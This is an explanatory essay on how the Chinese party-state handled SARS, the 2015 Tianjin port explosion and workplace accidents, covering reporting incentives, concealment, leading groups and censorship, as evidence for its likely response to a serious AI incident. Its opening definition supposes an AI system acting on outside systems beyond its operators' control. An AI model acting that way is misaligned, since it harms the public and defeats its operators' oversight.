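# What China's handling of SARS, COVID-19 and industrial disasters predicts about its response to a serious AI incident

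## How the Chinese party-state is organised to handle emergencies

China's large disasters this century include the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, an explosion at the port of Tianjin in 2015 and the outbreak of COVID-19 in Wuhan at the end of 2019. The party-state, which consists of the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, handled all three. It would also have to handle a serious AI incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes deaths, large losses or the failure of essential services, or acts on outside systems beyond its operators' control. Its response to the earlier disasters is therefore indirect evidence of how it would respond to an AI incident.

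China has parallel party and government bodies at the central, provincial, city and county levels. Below the centre, each level has a party committee under a secretary and a government under a governor, mayor or county head, whom the secretary outranks. The Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of party leaders headed by the general secretary (Xi Jinping since 2012), makes the final decisions. The State Council, the central government under the premier, carries them out through its ministries. Government departments used to coordinate the response to emergencies, but the party now leads it and the government implements the party's decisions. *Those Who Have Disappeared (Again)* (He, 2024) traces this shift to the years after 2013, when Xi made disaster management part of national security.

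### Why bad news is costly to report

Chinese mayors and other local leaders answer to the party organisation one level up rather than to voters. It appoints them, grades them every year and decides whether they are promoted. Some of the yearly targets work as vetoes, so one large protest can in theory cancel everything else an official achieved that year, according to *Structuring Crisis* (De Sapio, 2016), a dissertation on China's emergency bureaucracy.

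A county party secretary who hears of a leak at a chemical plant has a reason not to report it. A report counts against her record immediately, whereas her superiors may never learn of the leak if she keeps quiet and it stops. The city official who receives her report faces much the same choice, because the county's failures count against the city too. Ordinary Chinese understand this well. In March 2013 more than 16,000 dead pigs floated down the Huangpu River towards Shanghai, and local officials said the animals had frozen to death. The internet monitoring centre of the *People's Daily*, the party's own newspaper, summed up the public mood as "Pigs don't fear the cold. Officials fear responsibility" (quoted in De Sapio).

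Career incentives do not explain everything, though. Officials also have binding targets for work safety and environmental protection, but De Sapio points out that they pursue these less enthusiastically than they pursue social stability. In *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, an essay on the first months of COVID-19, Michael Swaine (2020) agrees that the system discourages junior officials from passing bad news upward, but he found no direct evidence in his sources on Wuhan that fear had this effect. He gives at least as much weight to procedure, above all to level-by-level reporting, in which each tier of officials must approve information before it goes higher.

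Bureaucratic rank can slow a warning even when nobody is trying to hide anything. On the night of 23 December 2003, a gas well blew out in Kaixian county, in the municipality of Chongqing, and released hydrogen sulphide over 28 villages. According to Suttmeier (2011) in *China's Management of Environmental Crises*, the drilling company was a state firm whose rank placed it under the municipal government, so procedure required it to notify the municipality first. The county was told an hour and a half after the blowout. More than 200 people died. Suttmeier leaves open whether an earlier call would have saved many of them, since the county had no equipment for entering the area safely and most residents had no telephone.

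### The usual course of a crisis

Swaine, a specialist in Chinese security policy, draws from earlier crises a general sequence that the authorities tend to follow. In a domestic emergency it runs like this:

1. Local authorities send the first details (what happened, who was involved) through established channels to the central body responsible for that kind of event.
2. The central body sends investigation teams to check the report, pass new information up and advise local officials.
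3. A senior central figure in charge of the field decides whether to inform the top leaders. Sometimes they already know, from the media or from informal channels of their own.
4. The top leaders agree among themselves how serious the matter is, and usually act only after that. They name one senior person to oversee the crisis, who as a rule heads a leading group.
5. Central supervisors inspect the localities and enforce compliance, while the centre adjusts its orders as expert teams and inspectors send in results.
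6. Throughout, propaganda officials, the media and the leaders themselves give the public an approved account of events and suppress rival ones.

A leading group is a body of senior officials, either permanent or formed for one crisis, that coordinates ministries and localities. China needs such groups because ministries and provinces hold the same rank, so neither can give the other orders. A group led by a premier or vice-premier can override both. The group's rank is a fair gauge of how seriously the leaders take a crisis. The State Council set up the SARS group in April 2003. The COVID-19 group, formed in January 2020, sat directly under the Politburo Standing Committee. Swaine notes that it had fewer members than the SARS group, that they held far higher party rank, and that none were health specialists.

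A central guidance group is a team the centre sends to the scene of an emergency to direct and inspect local officials. The one sent to Hubei province in January 2020 worked on the shortage of medical supplies and also looked into possible wrongdoing by the officials it was working with. This gives local leaders another reason to delay asking for help, because the group that provides it also investigates them.

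The top leaders, whatever resources they command, may be unable to respond to a crisis until a local official reports it and a central official passes the report on. The process is slow at those two steps but can be very fast after them. Swaine relied almost entirely on Chinese open sources, which the party controls, so his account is a better guide to the visible procedure than to any private debate among the leaders.

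The practice of issuing an approved account is much older than the rest of the emergency system. After an earthquake in Tonghai, Yunnan, in January 1970, the *People's Daily* gave neither the magnitude nor the casualties, and the death toll of 15,801 came out only thirty years later. Control has loosened at times. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, reporters from all over the country filed from the quake zone, though censors later closed off the subject of collapsed schools. One critic sees little of that openness left. When a stretch of expressway in Guangdong collapsed on 1 May 2024 and killed at least 48 people, a *Sanlian Life Weekly* article on those involved disappeared from the internet two hours after publication. A Caixin report that raised doubts about the quality of construction also disappeared quickly. The critic says that after such events police routinely seal off the area,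 only approved media get in, and officials put the victims' families up in hotels and ask them to avoid journalists. He selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens, but they closely match the last step of Swaine's sequence.

### The rules on paper

SARS exposed how badly Chinese agencies coordinated, and most of the formal system was built afterwards. In December 2005 the government set up what Suttmeier calls the "one office, four committees" system, comprising an emergency office inside the State Council and committees for natural disasters, work safety, food safety and public security. On 30 August 2007 the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted a general statute, the *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2007). It passed a thorough revision, the *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of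 China (Revised in 2024)*, on 28 June 2024. The revised law took effect on 1 November 2024.

It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents, and it divides the work into four phases:

- Prevention and preparation: governments register and inspect hazards, write contingency plans and stock supplies.
- Monitoring and early warning: they collect reports and issue alerts in four colours, from blue up to red.
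- Response and rescue: they may evacuate people, seal off areas, requisition property and ask firms to produce what the emergency requires.
- Recovery and reconstruction: they lift the emergency measures, establish the causes and report the lessons to the level above.

The county government is the first level responsible for responding. It must act at once and report to the next level up, though it may skip a level when necessary. Where conditions permit, it must report directly over a network, much as hospitals have been able to report infectious diseases since the reforms that followed SARS. For the gravest emergencies, Article 19 puts the State Council in charge under the premier, with power to set up a national command and send out work teams. Article 4 puts the whole system under the party's leadership. The COVID-19 leading group combined state and party leadership, as the premier headed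 it and it answered to the Politburo Standing Committee.

The party's role has also grown in the planning documents. The CPC Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the national emergency plan of February 2025 (*国家突发事件总体应急预案*), which replaced a 2005 decision that the State Council had issued alone. The plan's list of accidents includes network-security and data-security incidents alongside fires and industrial accidents.

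Some emergencies are covered both by their own law and by the general emergency law. According to Cao Yanlin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, local governments at the start of COVID-19 were unsure whether to apply the emergency law or the infectious-disease law. Under the revision, the infectious-disease law applies first and the emergency law covers whatever it leaves out. A new kind of emergency with no law of its own would presumably come under the emergency law from the start.

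The revised law is strict about honest reporting. China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) presented the revision as a measure for prompt disclosure. Article 61 of the National People's Congress's Chinese text, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), forbids late, false, concealed or incomplete reports, and forbids anyone to obstruct a report or to tell others to delay, falsify or conceal one. The penalty clause, Article 95, is softer, and provides for disciplining officials who conceal information where the concealment has had consequences. The county secretary whose leak stopped by itself would seem to fall outside that clause, although other rules or party discipline might still apply to her.

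The rules for workplace accidents are more exact. The State Council's 2007 regulation on reporting and investigating such accidents, *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*, sorts them into four grades. An accident needs to meet only one of the three thresholds to enter a grade. English translations of the grade names vary.

| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct losses (yuan) | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
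| Particularly major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | State Council, or a department it authorises |
| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million | Province |
| Relatively serious | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million | City |
| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million | County |

Once an accident kills 30 people, the province no longer runs the inquiry, so provincial officials have a reason to care about the death count. An accident that kills nobody can still reach the top severity grade on economic losses alone. The State Council may also order an inquiry into an accident without casualties if its social impact is bad enough.

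The regulation also gives the head of the firm one hour to inform the county authorities, and each tier then has two hours to pass the report up. News of a major accident should therefore reach the central ministry, through county, city and province, within seven hours. Investigators have 60 days to report, with one extension of up to 60 more, and may not release information without the team leader's permission.

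As issued in 2007, the regulation set fines of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for a firm that caused an ordinary accident and 1 million to 5 million yuan for a firm that concealed one. A firm that expected inspectors to find out would therefore pay much less if it reported the accident. Officials who conceal accidents face disciplinary action, and prosecution if they have committed a crime, but the regulation does not specify a fine or sentence for them.

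Accidents of the top grade, "particularly major", are rare. Jiang (2026), in *China reports drop in workplace accidents, fatalities in 2025*, reports more than 19,800 workplace accidents and over 18,000 deaths in 2025. Nine of the accidents were major and killed 129 people in total, and none was particularly major. The disasters that bring national leaders to the scene are a tiny and unusual sample, and a county may handle its ordinary accidents quite differently.

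Since 2018 the Ministry of Emergency Management has handled most emergency work, having taken over responsibility for natural disasters and accidents from other ministries and agencies. Public health emergencies remain with the National Health Commission, and social stability with the party's political and legal apparatus. An emergency that cut across those fields would still need a leading group.

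### Four questions for each case

Officials follow these rules to very different degrees under pressure, and four questions make the cases comparable.

The time a warning takes to reach the top leaders can differ by weeks from the time it takes to reach the public. The cause of each delay matters as well as its length. Concealment means withholding or falsifying information that an official or firm already has, so a delay that occurs because nobody has recognised the danger is not concealment.

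The rank of whoever takes command indicates how alarmed the central leadership is. Sending a vice-premier to the scene reflects a different level of alarm from setting up a leading group under the Politburo Standing Committee. The date of either step marks when the central leadership began to treat the event as its own responsibility.

Company managers, local officials or a minister may be punished for a disaster or for hiding it. The rank of those punished affects what the next official expects to suffer for reporting one.

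In a mobilisation, the central authorities order people, money and administrative power to be concentrated temporarily on one goal. Most of these arrangements end with the crisis, but some crises produce lasting laws and offices, as SARS did with an emergency office in 2005 and an emergency law in 2007.

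## SARS in 2003: concealment, then national mobilisation

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a pneumonia that emerged in southern China in late 2002 and reached about thirty countries. Breiman, Evans and colleagues (2003), in *Role of China in the Quest to Define and Control Severe Acute*, reported 5,327 cases and 348 deaths in mainland China by 26 June 2003. Officials hid the scale of Beijing's epidemic until 20 April. Eleven weeks later, the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that SARS was under control worldwide.

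### Guangdong, November 2002 to February 2003

The first known case occurred in Foshan, Guangdong province, on 16 November 2002. Health workers had noticed a "strange disease" by mid-December. On 2 January a team of experts went to Heyuan and concluded that a virus was responsible. The first team from the Ministry of Health reached Guangzhou, the provincial capital, on 20 January. The most detailed political account, a chapter in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), describes this as a fairly good start.

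Secrecy then slowed the response. On 27 January the experts' report went to the provincial health bureau marked "top secret", so only the province's most senior health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most of the staff were away for the Chinese New Year. The classification also stopped Guangdong's officials from discussing the disease with health departments in other provinces or in Hong Kong.

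Much of this silence was lawful. State-secrets rules made any outbreak of infectious disease secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorised, announced it. A doctor or journalist who disclosed an outbreak before then risked punishment for leaking. The infectious-disease law of 1989 let provinces publicise an epidemic only with the ministry's authorisation. Atypical pneumonia, the name doctors then used for SARS, was not on the law's list of diseases officials had to report.

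Some of the delay was due to honest error. The secret report did not mention that the disease was highly contagious. On 18 February the chief virologist at the national disease-control centre announced, after examining two samples, that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. According to *Pains and Gains from China's Experiences with Emerging Epidemics*, this mistake delayed the recognition of SARS. The ignorance left hospital staff badly exposed, and by the end of February they made up nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 cases.

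The public first heard of the outbreak on 8 February, when people in Guangzhou began texting each other about a "deadly flu". Two days later, local media carried a circular whose recommendations included disinfecting the air with vinegar fumes, and shops in some cities ran out of vinegar. On 11 February, 87 days after the first known case, provincial officials held press conferences and reported 305 cases. The Guangzhou government declared the illness "comprehensively" under control the same day.

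This openness lasted less than two weeks. On 23 February, after some newspapers questioned the government's handling of the outbreak, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage. An infected doctor from Guangzhou had checked into a Hong Kong hotel two days earlier, and people who caught the virus there carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

It is unclear how early the top leaders knew. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010) dates Guangdong's report to the central government to 8 February. According to the Institute of Medicine chapter, the health ministry learned of the disease in January, and the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, presumably told the vice-premier responsible for health. The top leaders issued their first explicit directive only on 2 April. The most likely reason for the delay is that they were preparing for the annual session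 of the National People's Congress in March, which was to install a new government.

### The hidden patients of Beijing

Doctors in Beijing identified their first case on 5 March, just as the congress was beginning. The patient was a 27-year-old businesswoman who had fallen ill while travelling in Guangdong. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2004), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003*, found that she was the source of infections in ten health workers and eight of her relatives, friends and colleagues. Health officials told the heads of the capital's military hospitals that the disease had arrived and forbade them to publicise it, to "ensure stability" during the meetings.

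Nobody outside the hospitals had a complete count of Beijing's SARS cases. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals under its own health system and withheld their figures from the ministry until mid-April. The city government thought it could manage alone, so it refused the ministry's help. It also kept the true situation from the party leadership. Zhang could not easily overrule the army or the city, because he had no seat on the Politburo and local governments controlled the staff and budgets of their own health bureaus. The epidemiologist Zeng Guang, who later lectured the leadership on the epidemic, recalled in Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013) that experts had the true total for Guangdong but not for Beijing. He also said that some officials had wanted the information kept secret.

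On 2 April the new premier, Wen Jiabao, chaired a State Council meeting on SARS. After a briefing from the health ministry, the meeting declared the disease "already under effective control" and put Zhang at the head of a leading group to deal with it. Zhang told reporters the next day that Beijing had had 12 cases and three deaths.

Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired army surgeon of 71, saw the minister's statement on television. He had been chief of surgery at the army's No. 301 Hospital, one of the best in China, and he phoned colleagues elsewhere to compare numbers. Another military hospital, No. 309, had alone admitted 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died. On 4 April Jiang sent a signed statement, with his home telephone numbers on it, to the state broadcaster and a Hong Kong television station, but neither replied.

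Susan Jakes, a correspondent for *Time*, received a copy of Jiang Yanyong's letter through a friend on 8 April. In Michigan Public's *My meeting with Jiang Yanyong, the Chinese doctor who dared speak* (2023), she says that a second source at a military hospital confirmed nearly every detail and that Jiang refused to be anonymous when she met him that afternoon. *Time* published *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003) that night. On 9 April a vice-minister of health said Beijing had 22 SARS cases in total and assured the public that this number was correct. By the end of that day the army had ordered Jiang to stop talking to foreign reporters.

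The following week a WHO team inspected hospitals in Beijing. Before the inspectors came, one hospital moved its SARS patients to a hotel. Another put them in ambulances and drove them around the city until the visit was over. Secrecy rules and ignorance had both contributed to the January delays in Guangdong, but the people who filled the ambulances in Beijing knew they were hiding SARS patients.

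### The reversal of 17–20 April

On 16 April Wolfgang Preiser, a member of the WHO team, said that military hospitals had SARS cases that the official figures left out. PBS NewsHour's *SARS in Beijing Worse Than Chinese Officials Reported* (2003) recorded that Chinese officials insisted the figures included them. The next day Hu Jintao, general secretary since November, chaired a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, which warned officials not to delay reports or cover up cases and told them to update the public periodically.

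Lower officials had barely responded to the State Council's meeting two weeks earlier, but they did respond to this one. Government media began publishing daily case numbers for every province. The health ministry ordered each province to report each day's cases by noon the next day, and local party and government leaders became personally accountable for SARS in their areas.

The leadership seems to have decided whom to punish after it ordered an end to the concealment. On 18 April the official news agency Xinhua announced a task force under Liu Qi, the party secretary of Beijing. Its deputy heads included Zhang and the city's mayor, Meng Xuenong. On the morning of 20 April foreign reporters still expected the two men at that day's press conference. Neither appeared, because the leadership had dismissed them. At the same time Beijing's official count rose from 37 cases to 339, according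 to Fewsmith's *China's Response to SARS*. Chan and colleagues' chronology also shows a roughly ninefold rise.

Sacking a minister during a crisis was rare but not new. Fewsmith points out that the leadership had removed a petroleum minister after an oil rig collapsed in 1980 and a railways minister after a series of train accidents in 1988. The replacements chosen in 2003 were more telling, because both had the standing to make uncooperative officials obey, which Zhang had lacked. Vice-premier Wu Yi took over the health ministry, and Wang Qishan, a former banker with powerful family connections, became mayor of Beijing. Liu, the dismissed mayor's superior, kept his post.

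Punishment then extended to lower-ranking officials. Official media reported on 8 May that more than 120 officials had lost their jobs or received other penalties for a "slack" response, and by the end of the month one estimate put the number disciplined at nearly 1,000. That figure includes officials punished for lax prevention as well as for hiding cases, so it doesn't show how many were punished for concealment.

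### The campaign

On 23 April the State Council set up its SARS Control and Prevention Headquarters with Wu Yi as commander-in-chief, and provinces, cities and counties set up similar headquarters. The same day the central government created a fund of 2 billion yuan (about US$250 million) to upgrade county hospitals and pay for the treatment of farmers and the urban poor. Local governments added 7 billion yuan, and treatment became free for SARS patients everywhere. Inspection teams went to 26 provinces to search government records for unreported cases.

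Beijing had the worst outbreak in the world, and on several days in late April more than 100 people entered hospital. The city's joint leading group directed the response through ten task forces. About 7,000 workers built a 1,000-bed hospital in eight days at Xiaotangshan, on the city's outskirts, finishing on 27 April. The army, which had withheld its patient numbers two weeks earlier, sent 1,200 medical staff to run it. The city closed schools, opened more than 60 clinics to screen patients with fever and, by 8 May, had moved all probable SARS patients into 16 hospitals. By 19 June it had quarantined 30,172 close contacts of patients.

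Elsewhere the campaign strongly resembled those of the Mao era. Guangdong mobilised 80 million people to clean houses and streets. Almost every village in the country was on alert, with roadside booths to check people entering or leaving. Local officials found it safer to overreact than to appear lenient, and until 2 June Shanghai quarantined visitors from badly affected areas for ten days even if they had no symptoms. In a town in Tianjin, thousands of residents ransacked a building they believed would house SARS patients. Police investigated 107 cases of people using the internet or mobile phones to spread "rumours" about the disease.

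It is hard to tell how much of this was necessary. Liang and colleagues, most of whom worked for Beijing's own health authorities, credit the city's measures with ending its outbreak. The evidence is strongest for the hospital measures, since health workers made up 18.7% of the probable cases admitted in March and April but only 10.7% of those admitted from May onwards. In Guangdong, however, new cases peaked in mid-February, two months before the national campaign, and then fell every week until May. Breiman and colleagues could not fully explain this decline.

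The accountability that drove the campaign also gave officials a new reason to falsify case numbers. According to the Institute of Medicine chapter, reported cases fell when senior leaders demanded fewer. But there is also evidence beyond those statistics that the outbreak ended. The WHO lifted its advice against travel to Beijing on 24 June, and the last two patients in the country left hospital on 16 August.

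### What forced the change

Premier Wen already suspected that the official figures were wrong before *Time* reported on Jiang's letter. On 7 April, the day before the article appeared, he visited the national disease-control centre and spoke about the military's failure to report its cases, according to press reports that Fewsmith cites. The official count did not change until twelve days after the article. Jiang's letter usually gets most of the credit for ending the concealment, and Jakes makes a good case for it, but these dates suggest that the letter was not the only cause.

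Jiang added detail that others could check. He was a senior army doctor, and he put his name to specific numbers at a specific hospital. Other doctors and officials then came forward, most of them anonymously, and confirmed that hospitals were hiding patients from the inspectors.

Unlike Jiang and the foreign press, the WHO could impose an immediate economic cost. On 2 April it advised people not to visit Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first such advisory in its 55-year history. Two days earlier *The Wall Street Journal* had called in an editorial for other countries to suspend all travel links with China. The State Council held its first meeting on SARS on the day of the advisory, and the Politburo Standing Committee met the day after Preiser's remarks about the military hospitals. The timing could be coincidental, but two such matches make that less likely. China Media Project, a group that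 studies the Chinese media, also attributes the change of course to international and domestic pressure.

Hu and Wen had their own reasons to act. They had only just taken office, and Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin, still commanded the army whose hospitals were withholding the figures. Zhang had been Jiang Zemin's personal physician, while Meng had risen through the Communist Youth League and was loyal to Hu. Dismissing one man from each camp made the punishment look less like a purge. Jiang Zemin made no public comment on SARS until 26 April, when he told a visiting Indian minister that China had achieved "obvious results" against it.

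The epidemic was also becoming too large to hide, as cases in Beijing rose rapidly between 16 and 19 April. No record of the Standing Committee's discussion is public, so any ranking of these causes has to be inferred from the dates. Most plausibly, outside pressure determined when the leaders acted, and their own political position made them willing to sacrifice a minister and a mayor. Outside information probably mattered as much as the pressure, since the State Council had declared the disease under control on 2 April, when it had only the ministry's briefing to go on.

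### What lasted

The most important legacy of SARS was the direct reporting system, an online network that lets hospitals report infectious diseases straight to the national disease-control centre. Until the mid-1980s, counties sent monthly totals by post through the city and the province to the ministry. *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014* puts the delay at 30 to 40 days. Computers later replaced some of the paper, but the figures still passed through every level.

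The new system went into use nationwide on 1 January 2004. A doctor who diagnoses a notifiable disease passes the details to a designated colleague, who enters them in a standard program. The record goes over a private network to a central database connected to disease-control centres and health departments at all levels. No tier has to approve the report or add it to a monthly total before Beijing can see it. The database records each patient's age, sex, occupation and location, so staff can spot a cluster on a map. Since 2008, software has also compared each county's weekly reports with those from earlier periods and flagged unusual rises.

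*Beyond pilotitis* (Huang, Blaschke and Lucas, 2017) puts the investment at about US$100 million. The system required reports on 37 diseases within 24 hours of diagnosis, with a two-hour deadline for SARS. By the end of 2010 it covered 68,000 facilities, including 97% of hospitals at county level and above, and received about 25,000 reports a day. It also had ordinary weaknesses: in 2007 about 29% of township facilities had to phone their reports to an institution with internet access, and staff complained about long hours of data entry.

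With the network, reports no longer needed each tier's approval, but a doctor still had to diagnose the case and a hospital had to choose to enter it. The network failed in Wuhan in December 2019.

On 12 May 2003 the State Council issued regulations on public health emergencies, under which it would set up a national headquarters for any serious epidemic or mass poisoning. Fewsmith thought one clause might be a breakthrough, because it placed army departments inside a body that the State Council oversaw. He was less impressed by the rest, since a 1989 law had already made it illegal to conceal dangerous outbreaks. The regulations required officials to report truthfully to their superiors but gave the public no right to be told. On the day the regulations came out, a Beijing newspaper warned that spreading SARS rumours could bring up to five years in prison.

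Government spending on public health almost doubled between 2002 and 2006. China also made reforms beyond health, passing the general emergency law and replacing "martial law" in its constitution with the broader "state of emergency". Lim, a sociologist of disasters, thinks most of the world missed the constitutional change.

China's leaders reacted much faster the next time. When the WHO raised its alert level for swine flu on 28 April 2009, Wen immediately called a cabinet meeting, and the Politburo Standing Committee met two days later, both before China had reported a single case. But this warning came from abroad, so no local official could have withheld it.

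The two senior men continued their careers after being dismissed. Zhang became a vice-chairman of the China Soong Ching Ling Foundation, a state-backed charity. Meng became governor of Shanxi province and resigned in 2008 after a mine-waste dam collapsed there.

Jiang Yanyong fared worse in the end. He was briefly a national hero in 2003, with his picture on billboards in Beijing. In February 2004 he wrote to the leadership again, this time about the gunshot victims his hospital had treated on the night of the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, and asked it to reverse the official verdict on the protests. The authorities detained him and his wife and interrogated them daily. He was punished for the Tiananmen letter, not the one about SARS, though that distinction might not reassure a doctor deciding whether to speak out. AsiaNews' *SARS hero in China asks Party to apologize for arresting him* reported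 that he wrote to the party in 2009 to demand an apology. He remained under state surveillance until his death on 11 March 2023, at the age of 91. His funeral was small and closed to the public, and Jakes found no mention of his death in the official media.

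## The Tianjin port explosion of 2015

On the night of 12 August 2015, a depot for dangerous goods exploded in the port of Tianjin, a city of more than 11 million people near Beijing. The explosion killed 165 people, more than five times the threshold for China's most serious official grade of workplace accident. Residents were posting videos of it within three minutes, so officials could not hide it the way Beijing's hospitals had hidden SARS patients. They tried instead to control what the public learned about its causes and death toll. Most of the concealment had happened earlier, while the depot's owner, a private firm called Ruihai International Logistics, was getting its permits.

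### Forty-two minutes

Most of the technical detail comes from the State Council's official inquiry report, *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2016). Ruihai held about 11,400 tonnes of dangerous goods that night. These included 680 tonnes of the poison sodium cyanide, more than 40 times the amount the site was designed for, and 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which explodes when strongly heated. Port rules banned storing ammonium nitrate there and required firms to move it directly between ship and vehicle.

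The fire began in a container of nitrocellulose, a cotton-like material that is safe only while damp. The manufacturers moistened it with alcohol and packed it in plastic bags, which they tied with cord instead of sealing. Ruihai's loaders handled the drums roughly and sometimes broke the packaging. The temperature reached 36°C that day, enough to heat the inside of a closed container to more than 65°C. The alcohol evaporated, and the dry nitrocellulose began to decompose and give off heat, which the container trapped. At 22:51 it caught fire. The flames spread from container to container until they reached the ammonium nitrate, which exploded at 23:34 with the force of about 15 tonnes of TNT. A second explosion 31 seconds later was equivalent to about 430 tonnes and left a crater 97 metres wide.

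The port's own fire brigade, stationed across the road, arrived within five minutes. The commander asked Ruihai's staff what was burning, but none of them knew. Containers blocked the lane the fire engines needed, and a crane failed to clear it. The crews pulled back and sprayed the stacks from outside while reinforcements came. They also moved more than 100 workers and residents away. Ruihai never warned the neighbouring firms, and the investigators concluded that this increased the casualties.

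The dead included 99 firefighters, 75 from the port brigade and 24 from the regular service. Eight people were still missing when the inquiry ended, and 798 had needed hospital treatment. By December the investigators had verified direct losses of 6.87 billion yuan and were still counting. Reuters' *Chinese Government Releases Report on Tianjin Blast* (2016) put that at US$1.05 billion, much less than insurers had estimated.

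Whether the firefighters made things worse is still disputed. Some of them believed that spraying water had fed the blaze, according to Reuters' *China says 49 detained for Tianjin blasts, losses at $1 billion*, but the inquiry rejected this. It did concede that the crews' ignorance of the chemicals had made some of their measures ineffective. The head of the inquiry had a conflict of interest because he came from the Ministry of Public Security, which ran the regular fire service.

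### How a connected firm got its permits

Ruihai is a clear case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves a firm it should be supervising. Yu Xuewei, a former executive of the state-owned chemicals group Sinochem, and Dong Shexuan, the son of a former port police chief, controlled the company. Xinhua later reported that these connections had helped it get permits despite numerous safety violations (Hong Kong Free Press, 2016). At least one registered shareholder was a stand-in, who told reporters he knew only that someone had used his identity card.

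Yu had worked in the trade for years and knew that a full licence needed the consent of several departments and took a long time. According to the State Council investigators, he gave money, shopping cards, meals and golf outings to two officials who handled port approvals. One of them, Li Zhigang, a deputy head of the city's port authority, then issued five letters that let Ruihai operate without the licence. No other company received such letters. Ruihai started building its depot in March 2013 without planning permission and was handling dangerous goods by May. For 11 months of the next two years it had neither a licence nor a letter. It received the full licence on 23 June 2015, seven weeks before the explosion.

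Bribery explains the letters, but it doesn't explain why so many other agencies failed to act. Each of them supervised only part of what went on at the site:

| Body | What it supervised | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjin transport commission (successor to the port authority) | Port licences, dangerous cargo | Approved operations it knew did not meet the legal conditions |
| Tianjin Port Group, a state-owned company | First check of building plans | A subsidiary changed "dangerous-goods store" to "warehouse" on Ruihai's application |
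| Port police fire brigade | Fire safety | Visited several times but never entered the customs zone |
| Tianjin customs | The customs zone, where the fire began | Let Ruihai use the zone before its registration was complete |
| District planning bureau | Planning permission | Did not visit, so it missed that the depot was already built and working |
| District work-safety bureau | Workplace safety | Its local branch knew Ruihai stored chemicals but treated it as an ordinary trading firm and did not inspect it |

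The lines of authority were also confused. The central government had handed the port over to the city, but the port's police and fire brigade still answered mainly to the transport ministry in Beijing. City departments had illegally delegated some of their powers to the Port Group, which did business with the firms it was checking. Other firms in the port, not just Ruihai, had long been storing ammonium nitrate against the rules. A firm without Ruihai's connections might have got away with some of the same violations.

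A single consultancy wrote both the preliminary and the final safety assessment of the site, which the rules forbid, and deliberately left out the site's failings. A 2001 regulation required a depot of this size to be at least 1,000 metres from public buildings and main transport lines, but one housing estate was only about 560 metres away. *Not all blast neighborhoods listed in safety check* (Tang, 2015) reported that the 161-page safety assessment, made public ten days after the explosion, listed only one residential compound, 970 metres from the site.

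According to Ruihai's environmental review, 100% of the public supported the location, based on a survey with 128 completed questionnaires. But residents told reporters that nobody had consulted them. *The Beijing News*, a city newspaper, took the claim from the review itself, according to GIJN's *Chinese Media Investigate Deadly Explosion in Tianjin*. The official inquiry later confirmed that Ruihai had submitted false public comments.

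### What the public learned, and when

Someone in Tianjin posted pictures of the fire to a group on the messaging app WeChat at 23:29, five minutes before the first explosion. According to China Media Project's reconstruction of what followed, the first videos of the explosions appeared at 23:37, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, ran a headline about a mushroom cloud at 23:49. The *People's Daily* posted a short item at 00:43. Tianjin's police did not confirm the explosion until 02:44, more than three hours after it happened. The International Business Times reported that Tianjin Television was still showing a Korean soap opera eight hours after the explosion while its reporters waited for permission to cover the story.

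The city held its first important press conference at 16:30 on 13 August. Wen Wurui, head of the environmental protection bureau, said that six air pollutants were within the normal range. Science and Technology Daily (2015) pointed out that these were the six in the national air-quality standard. The standard includes fine particles and ozone but not cyanide. A reporter then asked how far from housing a firm had to store dangerous materials. Wen said there was "a standard limit" and trailed off, while the five men on the platform looked at one another. State television, which was broadcasting live, cut back to a surprised presenter. ChinaFile's *4 Questions Chinese Want Answered After Deadly Tianjin Blast* (2015) describes the scene and records how widely internet users mocked it.

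At another press conference Gao Huaiyou, deputy head of the city's work-safety bureau, said he could not provide an accurate list of the chemicals. According to the Zhengzhou Evening News (2015), he said that the stock changed constantly, the explosion had wrecked the company's offices, and its managers gave conflicting accounts. This may well have been true, as the inquiry later had to piece the list together from customs, port and maritime databases, witness statements and manufacturers' records. But much of that information was already in government computers when Gao spoke, and nobody had assembled it. Prosecutors ordered his arrest four weeks later.

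The death toll caused more anger. Caixin, a business magazine, reported that the first firefighters to reach the site were contract workers outside the regular service. Their families could find no mention of them in official notices. During the fourth press conference, on 15 August, people who said they were relatives pounded on the doors and shouted that they could not reach the men. Officials had announced about 50 deaths by 14 August and 114 by 17 August. The final figure does include the port brigade, which lost three times as many people as the regular service.

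Propaganda officials had started issuing orders on 13 August. Xiao Qiang, whose website China Digital Times publishes leaked censorship instructions, read some of these orders out on Texas Public Radio (2015). Officials told the media to use only authorised state reports and not to broadcast live, and forbade journalists to discuss the explosion even on their own social media accounts. Over the next two days the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, acted against more than 360 social media accounts. It closed about 160 permanently and suspended the rest, according to the University of Sydney's *Tianjin disaster takes social news sharing to new levels in China* (2015). It also shut 18 websites and suspended 32 more. At the end of August the authorities said they had punished 197 people for online rumours, though this total also covered rumours about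 that summer's stock-market crash.

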